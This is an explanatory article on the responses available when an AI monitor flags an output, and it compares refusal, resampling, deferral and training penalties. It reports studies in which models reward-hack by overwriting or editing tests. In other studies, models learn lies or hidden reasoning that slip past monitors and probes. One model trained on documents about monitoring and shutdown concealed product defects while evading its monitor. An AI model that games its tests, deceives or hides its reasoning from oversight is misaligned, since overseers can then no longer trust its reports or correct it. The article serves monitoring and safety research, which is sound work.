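# Refusing, Regenerating or Deferring Flagged AI Outputs Instead of Training Against the Monitor

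## What can be done with an output that a monitor flags?

Companies that build language models often run a second system, called a monitor, to catch the model's bad outputs, which range from instructions for making a weapon to code that fakes its own test results. The monitor scores the model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of bad behaviour, and raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold the operator has chosen. Monitors matter a great deal for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, because nobody can watch every step. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies.

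When a monitor flags an output, the developer can use the monitor's verdict in training so that the model learns to produce fewer such outputs. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and withhold the output, generate another, or pass the case to a more trusted model or a person. Training may improve the model, but it can also lead to obfuscation, in which the bad behaviour continues in a form that the monitor no longer detects.

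### Kinds of monitor

Many monitors are language models instructed to look for trouble. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it plans those actions before answering. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer and leaving the reasoning alone, so the reasoning can contain things that the answer would not, such as an intention to cheat. Some models have written "Let's hack" before cheating. The same researchers warn that the chain of thought is an incomplete record, and that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety on tasks a model could do without writing anything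 down.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that reading everything with a second language model could double the cost of running the system if the monitor is about as capable as the model. They studied a cheaper monitor, the activation probe. A language model turns each word into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it computes what comes next. A probe is a very small classifier that computes a score from these numbers. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only added cost is the probe itself. The best probes were about as good at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks as monitors built from full Gemini models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones.

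Probes may also detect things that reasoning text leaves out. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that probes caught cheating that chain-of-thought monitors had missed.

A small classifier is a language model trained to make a single judgement, and it falls between a probe and a full-sized model in size. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers adapted the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4 against requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier scored each answer in batches while Opus 4 was still writing it, and always together with the user's request, because some answers look harmless without the question.

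### From a score to a flag

A monitor gives each output x a score s(x) and flags x when s(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold. It can make two errors: a false alarm, which is a good output that it flags, and a miss, which is a bad output that it doesn't flag. (Papers on verifiers, which check whether an answer is correct, call a miss a false positive, because there a "positive" is an answer that passes.) The scores of good and bad outputs overlap in practice, so no threshold eliminates both errors. Lowering τ catches more bad outputs but also flags more good ones.

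The operator chooses the threshold, and published systems differ widely. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a probe that scored outputs from 0 to 1 and a language-model judge that scored them from 0 to 10, and set both thresholds to flag 5% of good outputs in a validation set. Cunningham and colleagues allowed fewer false alarms, setting their classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

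Much of this spread comes from differences in what happens after a flag. A refusal annoys a customer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that if the flag only sends the case to a second, more careful check, a false alarm by the first filter uses some computation and the user never notices. In one version of Anthropic's system, a lightweight classifier passed roughly 10% of all traffic to a better one. Refusing that much traffic would have made the product unusable. The final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for the company's previous system.

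A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of traffic it sees. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, on harmless chemistry questions, its monitor wrongly flagged 1.50% of those from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level. An operator who had tuned the system on everyday chat would get far more false alarms than expected if the customers were chemists.

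A good score on a detection benchmark does not show that acting on the flags will help. A common benchmark measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could still lower the success rate of the system it was meant to improve.

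### A running example

The later comparisons use invented but plausible numbers. Suppose a model answers 10,000 requests and 1% of its outputs are bad before any monitor acts, which is called the base rate. The monitor flags 90% of the bad outputs and 2% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All outputs | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

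Of the 9,712 outputs that pass, 10 are bad, or 0.10%, which is about a tenth of the share before monitoring. But only 90 of the monitor's 288 flags are right, a little under a third. Although the monitor clears 98% of good outputs, good outputs outnumber bad ones here by 99 to 1, so the 2% it wrongly flags amount to 198 outputs, more than the 90 bad ones it catches.

The general formula is short. With base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of bad outputs among those that pass is

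b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

Suppose a lower threshold caught 95% of bad outputs but also flagged 5% of good ones. The monitor would then flag 590 outputs and miss 5 bad ones instead of 10. For each additional bad output it caught, it would flag about 59 more good ones. Whether the lower threshold is worth using depends on how much harm a bad output does and on what happens to the flagged outputs.

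The base rate matters just as much, and it is sometimes far above 1%. Goodfire tested three capable open models on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking, a form of cheating explained below, in 50% to 96% of attempts. At a base rate of 50%, 98% of the example monitor's flags would be correct, but 500 bad outputs would pass and make up over 9% of everything delivered. A developer who looked only at the monitor's error rates would miss this difference, because those rates are the same in both cases.

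### Five responses

Two of the possible responses to a flagged output use reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely. The scoring rule rarely captures exactly what the developer wants, which leaves room for reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward through a loophole without doing the task as intended.

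*Penalising* a flagged output in training means lowering its reward. In the coding tasks that Wong and colleagues set for a small open model, Qwen3-4B, a solution earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the model could also collect the reward by overwriting the tests. The penalty for a flagged attempt was 3.0, so a detected cheat kept only the 0.5 for compiling. They then simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. Under that monitor, cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt earned about 1.25, even though only around 35% of honest attempts succeeded. When it works, penalising offers more than any other response on this list, because it changes the weights and so affects later outputs, including those that no monitor ever scores.

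*Screening* also takes place during training, but the developer drops the flagged attempt instead of punishing it. Wong and colleagues had their model produce 16 answers to each problem. If a monitor flagged three of them, only the other 13 would determine how the weights change. The update neither rewards the cheating that the monitor detects nor directly discourages it. If the monitor misses an answer that cheats, that answer stays in the batch and receives its full reward.

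With *refusal*, the system withholds the flagged output and delivers nothing in its place, except perhaps a notice. The model's weights don't change, so it remains as likely to produce bad outputs as before. In the running example, 288 people would get no answer, including 198 who would otherwise have received a good one.

*Resampling* discards the flagged output and asks the same model again, relying on the randomness in text generation to produce a different one. The monitor then checks the new output. Again, the model's weights stay the same and only the delivered answer changes. A user whose good answer set off a false alarm will often get another good answer a few seconds later. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with a high rate of false alarms could be useful where resampling takes little compute. The risk is that a bad output gets past the monitor on the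 second try.

*Deferral* hands the case to a human reviewer or to a model that the operators have more reason to trust with it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which monitoring triggers automated safeguards or human review. Deferral does not change the monitored model's weights, and the user may still get a proper answer from a different source. However, it creates work for the reviewer, who in the running example would receive 288 cases and find nothing wrong in 198 of them. Large operators therefore tend to arrange their checks as a cascade, in which only unsettled cases reach the next step, which takes more compute or human time. The layers listed in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) run from activation probes through several automated reviewers to a human response.

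### Three yardsticks

One measure for comparing these responses is the number of bad outputs delivered. In the example, that number is 100 without a monitor and 10 with refusal. For an agent, the count has to include actions carried out, because deleting a database is as irreversible as publishing an answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors meant to block an agent's actions before they cause harm.

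Refusing flagged outputs also loses useful answers, 198 of them in the example, or 2% of the good outputs. The system's coverage, the share of requests that it answers, falls to 97.12%. Resampling and deferral exist largely to recover some of these answers, but they require extra computation, time or staff. Training against the monitor can lose useful answers too, and the loss is harder to see, because mistakenly penalizing good work teaches the model to do less of it.

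The remaining criterion is optimization pressure, meaning how far a procedure shifts the model's outputs toward whatever the monitor accepts, which includes both good outputs and bad ones it misses. Under refusal, the model still produces about 100 bad outputs in every 10,000, and the operator sees about 90 of them. If the developer instead penalises flagged outputs in training, the new model might produce only 40 bad outputs in 10,000, all of them missed by the monitor. That model would misbehave less than half as often, but users would receive 40 bad outputs instead of about 10, and the operator would have no sign that anything was wrong.

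The case is hypothetical, and real training may end better or worse. Training can also put pressure on the chain of thought indirectly. Korbak and colleagues give the example of rewarding only the final answer for looking good, which may still alter the chain of thought because largely the same weights produce both. In 2025 they listed as an open question how much direct or indirect pressure the chain of thought can take before monitoring it stops being informative.

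## What happens when a model is trained against its monitor?

Penalizing flagged outputs gives a model two ways to earn more reward. It can stop behaving badly, or it can keep behaving badly in ways the monitor misses. The training algorithm receives only a number for each attempt, and both changes raise that number equally. Researchers have produced both results, in one case from the same setup with a few settings changed.

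### Two changes, one reward

In the coding tasks of Wong and colleagues, an attempt earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and loses 3.0 if the monitor flags it. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group of 16, then makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. The following example shows one group with an invented mix of attempts, all of which compile.

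| Attempts | Reward for each | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 honest, tests passed | 3.5 | +2.06 |
| 6 honest, tests failed | 0.5 | −0.94 |
| 5 cheating, flagged | 0.5 | −0.94 |
| 1 cheating, missed | 3.5 | +2.06 |

Training reinforces the missed cheat as much as each honest solution. The other five cheats become less likely, so the model will probably cheat less in the next round. But a larger share of the remaining cheating will be the kind the monitor missed. After hundreds of these rounds, the number of flags may be a poor guide to how much cheating is left.

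Honesty has a head start in this group, with four successful attempts against one missed cheat. Whether it keeps the lead depends on the average payoffs. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt passes the tests, m the monitor's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. If every cheat passes the tests, then

cheating earns 0.5 + 3m on average, and

honest work earns 0.5 + 3(p − f).

Honesty therefore has the higher payoff only when p is greater than m + f. With the 35% success rate and 10% random error of the simulated monitor described earlier, the formulas reproduce its payoffs of 0.8 and 1.25. Under the same monitor, cheating would have the higher payoff on problems the model solved less than 20% of the time.

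Task difficulty also affects cheating, even when the monitor stays the same. Wong and colleagues switched to easier problems, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, the share of training runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average in runs of 400 steps. Easier problems also reduced cheating in the runs with penalties.

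The formulas assume a fixed miss rate, but real monitors do worse than this suggests. A miss rate of 10% can mean that a monitor misses one in ten of every kind of cheat, or that it misses every instance of one uncommon kind. The model can't learn to predict random misses, but if the misses follow a pattern, it can shift toward cheats that fit the pattern and collect the full reward almost every time.

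To separate the two cases, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as a real probe and a real language-model judge that were equally or more accurate before training. In another comparison, accuracy on a fixed test set was again a poor predictor of performance during training. Four judges scored about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy when a model was trained against them.

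The penalty can also be too small or too large. When it was light or rare, the model learned to cheat despite it and had no need to evade the monitor. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating but made satisfying the monitor a larger part of what the model was learning to do. In the most extreme setting, a double-weight penalty that grew with the monitor's score, 40% of the runs broke down, with the model giving only wrong answers while its activations drifted away from what the probe could detect.

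### Penalising the chain of thought

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers gave the first experimental demonstration of obfuscation in a chain of thought, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025). They had already found that reading a model's reasoning helped a monitor catch cheating. While OpenAI was training a frontier model, a monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions caught 95% of the instances of two widespread cheats, while one that read only the actions and final outputs caught 60%.

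The experiment used a less advanced agent, which had to repair small codebases until all the tests passed. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers could detect this cheating by undoing the edits and rerunning the original tests. Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on, and it wrote openly about it. By the halfway point, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case.

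Baker and colleagues then rewarded attempts only if they passed the tests without setting off the monitor. The resulting agent solved more tasks honestly than the first one and cheated less. However, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheats that the monitor flagged fell to almost zero. A developer with no other way to check for cheating would have seen almost no sign of it.

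The researchers also tried the same monitor as a filter on the unpenalised agent, rejecting flagged solutions and letting the agent try again up to 32 times. Early in training, the penalty worked better than the filter, as the penalised agent found more honest solutions and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the rate of cheating among accepted solutions began to climb quickly for the penalised agent but stayed low for the filtered one. However, midway through training, the unpenalised agent often produced nothing acceptable in 32 tries.

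In principle, a developer could stop training just before the turning point and keep the early gains. But Baker and colleagues could locate that point only because they had a test for cheating that didn't depend on the monitor, and they warn that developers will often lack such a test as tasks grow more complex.

The experiment probably overstates how fast a well-built monitor would fail. Its monitor read only the agent's reasoning, so the agent could change what it wrote and keep cheating openly in its actions. The researchers chose this design to study pressure on the reasoning alone, and they acknowledge that cheats this simple were possible only because of it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on using monitor signals in training, relays a comment by Josh Levy that the design made obfuscation the easiest option for the agent. If the monitor had also read the actions,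 honest work might have been easier to learn than cheating that looked innocent in both the reasoning and the actions.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) later described a similar change in a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

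If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in hacking, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46. Unmentioned hacking would therefore roughly quadruple, while mentioned hacking would fall by only about a tenth, far less than the 61% drop, which counts words.

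Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning, which removed the direct pressure. In that run, wording related to hacking stayed roughly constant, so it is unlikely that models just stop using such words as training goes on. The comparison is less informative about the 26% rise in hacking itself, since a flawed reward can increase cheating without any monitor, as it did for OpenAI's unpenalised agent.

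Unlike those two studies, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately pushed obfuscation as far as it would go, because they wanted a badly damaged model to repair. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to pass visible tests on programming problems while evading a chain-of-thought monitor, and selected a version that often cheated without revealing it. This version cheated in 86.3% of its attempts. The monitor flagged cheats less often than other attempts, at 1.4% compared with 2.9%. In 1,000 attempts, there would be 863 cheats and only about 16 flags, 4 of them false alarms.

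Anwar and colleagues made the repair without a monitor, by training the model to increase the mutual information between its reasoning Z and its output O for a given prompt X, written I(O; Z | X). This quantity measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. They estimated it by sampling several pairs of reasoning and output for each prompt. A piece of reasoning earned more reward when its own output was much more probable after it than after the other pieces of reasoning. They also limited how far the model could change which output follows from a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

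After this training, the model cheated in 26.6% of attempts, and the monitor caught only 37.4% of those cheats, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85 in every 100 attempts to about 17. Without the limit, the model cheated in only 10.7% of attempts and the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheats, but the monitor also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other attempts. Most of the gain in correct solutions came from the model producing reasoning that already led to correct code, so the training changed the model's behaviour as well as making cheating easier to detect.

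### When the penalty touches only the output

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) found that penalising bad outputs can obfuscate a model's reasoning even if the reasoning is never scored, and identified two ways this happens. The finding applies to OpenAI's earlier proposal to train only against monitors that cannot read the chain of thought.

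Training a model against a monitor that scores only its outputs may also make its chain of thought look safe, in two ways. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking text elsewhere, including in its chain of thought. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so innocent-looking reasoning may make an innocent-looking answer more likely. When that answer earns a high reward, the algorithm also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, so over time it favours innocent-looking reasoning.

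The two routes call for different remedies. A developer could counter generalisation by weakening the link between the part of the system that writes the reasoning and the part that writes the answer. To counter reinforcement through the answer, the developer could keep the output penalty from updating the reasoning. Drori and colleagues tested two mitigations for these problems and got a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training, without sacrificing either. Keeping a monitor away from the reasoning therefore helps less than it seems to, unless the training method also keeps the penalty from affecting the reasoning.

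Obfuscation learned this way may also spread to tasks the model did not see in training. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and colleagues in which obfuscation caused by training on outputs did so.

The problem also occurs without a chain of thought. Wong and colleagues trained their model to answer without written reasoning, so their judges read only outputs and their probes read only activations. Most runs with a simple penalty still ended in cheating. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43%. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three judges that had played no part in training fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have stayed accurate. Still, a developer can't assume that a language-model judge kept in reserve will catch cheating that the judge used in training no longer catches.

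### When training produced honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) obtained both honest and deceptive models from one setup. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a question to an AI assistant, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app that, according to the background, recommended unsuitable content to children.

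The lie detector was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It assisted simulated human raters, for whom an undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A separate network, called a reward model, learned to predict these preferences and then scored the answers of the model being trained.

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie earns 2 − 3t points on average, which is less than the 1 point for the truth when t exceeds one third. Based on this average, a detector that caught half of all lies should have made honesty the better policy.

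When Cundy and Gleave trained a model using GRPO and a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the resulting model's answers were lies, and almost all of them scored below the detector's threshold. The model had evidently moved toward lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of the answers were lies. Models went from mostly deceptive to mostly honest at a detection rate somewhere between 60% and 75%, and the better reward model required the higher rate. Cundy and Gleave suggest that at high detection rates, undetected lies become too rare for the reward model to learn what sets them apart, but they doubt that this explains the whole effect.

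These results fit the pattern of random and systematic errors in the coding tasks. A detector has to make lies that raise reward too rare for training to teach the model to produce them reliably, even if the average lie already lowers reward.

KL regularisation also made a difference. It subtracts a charge from the reward for moving away from a reference model, so that training maximises

R − β · KL.

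Here R is the reward, KL is the KL divergence between the new model's answers and the reference model's, measured in nats, and β is the penalty per nat. A divergence of one nat means that the new model's typical answers are about 2.7 times as likely under it as under the reference. At the default β of 0.1, a divergence of 10 nats would subtract 1 point, which is the whole advantage of an undetected lie over the truth on the raters' scale. At a β of 0.001, the same divergence would subtract a hundredth of a point.

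When Cundy and Gleave trained models with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the result depended on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With β below 0.05, about 90% of the trained models' answers were undetected lies. As β rose, the share of lies fell toward zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. The penalty favoured honesty because the reference model was mostly honest, so a model had to move far from it to switch entirely to lying. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether frontier developers could use such strong regularisation, since reasoning models tend to be trained with ever lower values of β.

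The training algorithm also mattered. GRPO is an on-policy method, so the model writes its own answers during training and learns from their scores, which lets it try many variations and find those that pass. Cundy and Gleave used direct preference optimization (DPO) off-policy, with the model learning from a fixed set of answer pairs written in advance. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and in 15% with a detector that caught 82% of lies. The original Llama model lied in about 22%. However, on-policy methods generally train better models, and the exploration that makes those models better also helps them find lies that the detector misses.

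False alarms can undo some of the benefit of a higher detection rate. In a preliminary variant, a flag lowered the reward directly, without a human checking whether the answer was a lie, so truthful answers were penalised whenever the detector wrongly flagged them. Lying became rarer as the detection rate rose to between 80% and 90%, then increased again above 90%, where false alarms were common, possibly because penalties on honest answers reveal what the detector responds to besides lying.

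Many of the deceptive models' lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. One would expect this from a penalty tied to a threshold, because scoring far below the threshold earns no further reward.

The study has limits that matter for larger systems. It used one dataset, simulated raters and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The detector also read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained. Training could therefore lower the detector's score by changing the model's text, but not by changing only its activations.

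*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, examined a more realistic case, in which models doing coding tasks learned by themselves to write solutions that fit only the test cases. The researchers penalised them using probes trained to recognise deception in other kinds of text. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, some models learned to obfuscate in their activations and some in their outputs, but strong enough KL regularisation combined with a high enough penalty produced honest models.

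FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) that probes should be harder to evade than monitors that read text. A model needs its internal representations to do its work, so suppressing them tends to damage its abilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning also puts less pressure on activations than on outputs.

Wong and colleagues partly contradict the earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues. They found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to make a model's activations shift away from what a probe could detect. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first moved toward outputs that the probe already misclassified. Its activations shifted later, once cheating had become dominant. That order supports FAR.AI's view that activations are harder to change than outputs, but it also suggests that they will change if training continues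 for long enough.

Training can damage the monitor even when the model behaves well at the end of the run. Wong and colleagues built another probe from examples of the exact form of cheating their model learned, and this probe kept cheating down. Yet when they changed the random seed, which mainly altered the order of the training problems, the model's activations drifted at least as far as they had with the ordinary probes. The run would have looked successful to a developer, but the probe would have been less reliable afterwards. Both sets of results come from small experiments, and nobody has yet settled how much of the disagreement comes from the probes, the models or the strength of regularisation.

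### Predicting the result from the rewards

Kaufmann and colleagues have proposed a way to predict before training whether a chain of thought will remain informative. Their paper is *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces its abstract. They divide the reward into a term that depends on the final output and a term that depends on the reasoning:

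R = R(output) + R(reasoning).

The terms are in conflict when one penalises the reasoning that helps a model earn the other, the output reward. They are aligned when the same reasoning does well on both, and orthogonal when raising one has no particular effect on the other. The framework predicts that conflicting terms will make the reasoning less useful to a monitor, aligned terms will make it more useful, and orthogonal terms will leave its usefulness unchanged. In the experiments, conflicting terms did reduce monitorability and were also difficult to optimise.

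OpenAI's experiment is a clear case of conflict. Cheating earned the output reward, planning to cheat helped the agent do it, and the monitor penalised the plan. The framework correctly predicts that the reasoning would stop revealing the cheating. It makes the same prediction for Google's small run. It also fits the comparison run, where there was no direct pressure on the reasoning and the wording stayed stable.

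Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting terms are difficult to optimise, which is harder to reconcile with how thoroughly OpenAI's agent learned to satisfy its monitor. The agent probably managed this because editing a test takes little planning, so it lost almost nothing by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues expected complex cheats to be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, though they also expected more capable models to get better at doing so.

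Length penalties test the orthogonal case because they target how much a model writes, regardless of the content. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three such methods on three reasoning models and reaches the qualified conclusion in its title. Anwar and colleagues did find some harm when they trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. Another language model rated the completeness and readability of its reasoning from 0 to 4. After 200 steps, the combined score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on one set of science questions and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader exam. These losses, about 8% and 2%, are far smaller than the collapse under a conflicting reward. "Orthogonal" is thus a fair approximation for length penalties, although shorter reasoning does leave out some information that a monitor could have used.

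The mutual-information reward looks like an aligned term, since it is higher when the model's reasoning predicts its output. It made the damaged model easier to monitor, as the framework would predict. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and co-authors used a similar reward during training against a monitor and found that it prevented obfuscation. An aligned term may therefore offset a conflicting one, at least in the environments they tested.

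A label of "in conflict" is not enough to predict how a model will behave. In the lie-detector experiments, the raters rewarded undetected lies and the detector penalised detected ones. Some of the models still became honest despite this deliberate conflict, although it concerned outputs rather than a chain of thought. The framework is better at identifying an incentive to obfuscate than at predicting whether a model will obfuscate in a particular run, which also depends on what the monitor misses, the regularisation and the amount of exploration.

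Drori and colleagues found that training on outputs alone can affect the chain of thought. This exposes a larger gap in the framework, because a developer who applied it literally would find no reward term for reasoning to classify and would expect no effect. The framework needs to count indirect pressure on the reasoning, which depends on the training method as well as the reward.

In at least one experiment, a model often evaded its monitor after training that involved no reward. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues in which GPT-OSS-120B was trained on invented documents. Some taught it to conceal product defects from customers, and others described a chain-of-thought monitor and the threat of a shutdown if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. None contained an example of obfuscated reasoning. After training, the model denied a defect in 55.6%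 of the conversations where one existed, up from 0.7%, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

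## Why does rejecting outputs press less hard on a monitor than training does?

When a developer trains a model against a monitor, each update raises the probability of whatever earned a high reward, and the next update starts from the changed model. A system that only rejects flagged outputs keeps drawing from the same model, so the developer can calculate in advance how much rejection can raise the probability that a particular bad output the monitor misses reaches a user.

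### How much more likely can a miss become?

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model produces y, a bad output that the monitor lets through, in a single draw.

Under refusal, the user receives y only if the model produces it on its one draw, so the probability stays at π(y). Deferral also leaves this probability unchanged, apart from the chance that the trusted model or person makes the same mistake. The number of misses does not increase, but they become a slightly larger share of the delivered answers because the system delivers fewer answers.

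Resampling gives y further chances to appear. Let P(accept) be the probability that a draw passes the monitor. The user can receive y on the first draw, or on the second if the monitor flagged the first, and so on, which adds up to

π(y) + (1 − P(accept))·π(y) + (1 − P(accept))²·π(y) + … = π(y) / P(accept).

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for any system that redraws until a score meets a threshold. The average number of draws is also 1/P(accept). In the running example, 9,712 of 10,000 outputs pass, so P(accept) is 0.9712 and each miss becomes 1.03 times as likely. If every prompt behaved like the average one, users would receive 10.3 bad outputs in 10,000 instead of 10, and about 9,990 good ones instead of 9,702.

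A system can also use best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and delivers the one with the best score, meaning the least suspicious one when a monitor does the scoring. If the model produces an output y with probability π(y), then y appears n·π(y) times on average among the n draws. The system can deliver y only if it appears, so best-of-n makes y at most n times as likely, and the actual change depends on y's score. Beirami and colleagues derive an exact formula, which implies that a rare output that outscores a share u of the model's other outputs becomes about n·u^(n−1) times as likely. With n = 16, only outputs in roughly the top 17% become more likely. An output that outscores 95% of the others becomes 7.4 times as likely, while one in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

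Best-of-n can therefore reduce or increase the number of misses that reach users. If the ten misses in the running example had only just avoided a flag, best-of-16 would almost never deliver one. If the monitor had rated them the least suspicious of all the outputs, users would receive about 159 misses in every 10,000 outputs, more than the 100 bad outputs they would have received with no monitor.

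Training has no such ceiling. In principle, it could raise the number of misses from ten to all 10,000 outputs, a factor of 1,000. One model in the lie-detector experiments came close, with undetected lies in most of its answers.

KL regularisation, with its charge of β per nat, does impose a limit. The ideal result of such training is a model that produces each output with probability proportional to

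π(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward. If one output earns a point more than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of exp(1/β). If the reward in the lie-detector experiments had exactly matched the raters' one-point preference for an undetected lie over the truth, the default β of 0.1 would have allowed the odds of such a lie to grow about 22,000-fold, and a β of 1 would have allowed them to grow 2.7-fold. Real training runs need not reach this ideal.

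The same formula helps explain why training presses harder on the monitor. If only passing the monitor earned reward, the probabilities of all accepted outputs would grow by the same factor, and with a very small but positive β the ideal trained model would behave almost exactly like the original model with resampling. But real training usually adds a reward for the task, which can favour misses over honest work, as it favoured missed cheats over honest failures in the coding tasks. Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps the model close to its original mix of accepted outputs, and a model that produced only misses would get the full reward for passing the monitor.

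### The same comparison in KL divergence

The KL divergence of the new output distribution from the old one is the average logarithm of these factors over the outputs the new procedure delivers. Resampling multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, 1/P(accept), so its KL divergence is −ln P(accept), or 0.03 nats in the running example. For best-of-n, averaging the logarithm of n·u^(n−1) gives ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16.

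Beirami and colleagues prove that the second formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

| Response | Most that a given miss can grow | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or deferral | No growth | 0 |
| Resampling until acceptance | 1/P(accept), here 1.03 times | −ln P(accept), here 0.03 nats |
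| Best of 16 | 16 times | At most 1.84 nats |
| Training without a KL limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

Resampling is also the smallest change that replaces every flagged output with an accepted one. For any distribution q that contains only accepted outputs,

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ π given acceptance) − ln P(accept).

The first term on the right is zero for resampling and positive for everything else. In the running example, a model trained until the monitor never flags it must therefore have moved at least 0.03 nats. Any further movement changes the mix of accepted outputs, perhaps toward better answers or toward misses.

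### Passing a threshold and chasing the highest score

A threshold treats all accepted outputs alike. In the running example, 9,702 good outputs pass the monitor for every 10 bad ones, and resampling delivers them in the same proportion. Allowing more draws barely changes this, because the system stops at the first output that passes. Best-of-n instead picks the output the monitor ranks highest, so each additional draw shifts the choice further toward the top of the monitor's ranking.

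A mistaken score does the most damage at the top of the ranking. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much. Similarly, the best-scoring of many outputs is often one whose score is better than it deserves.

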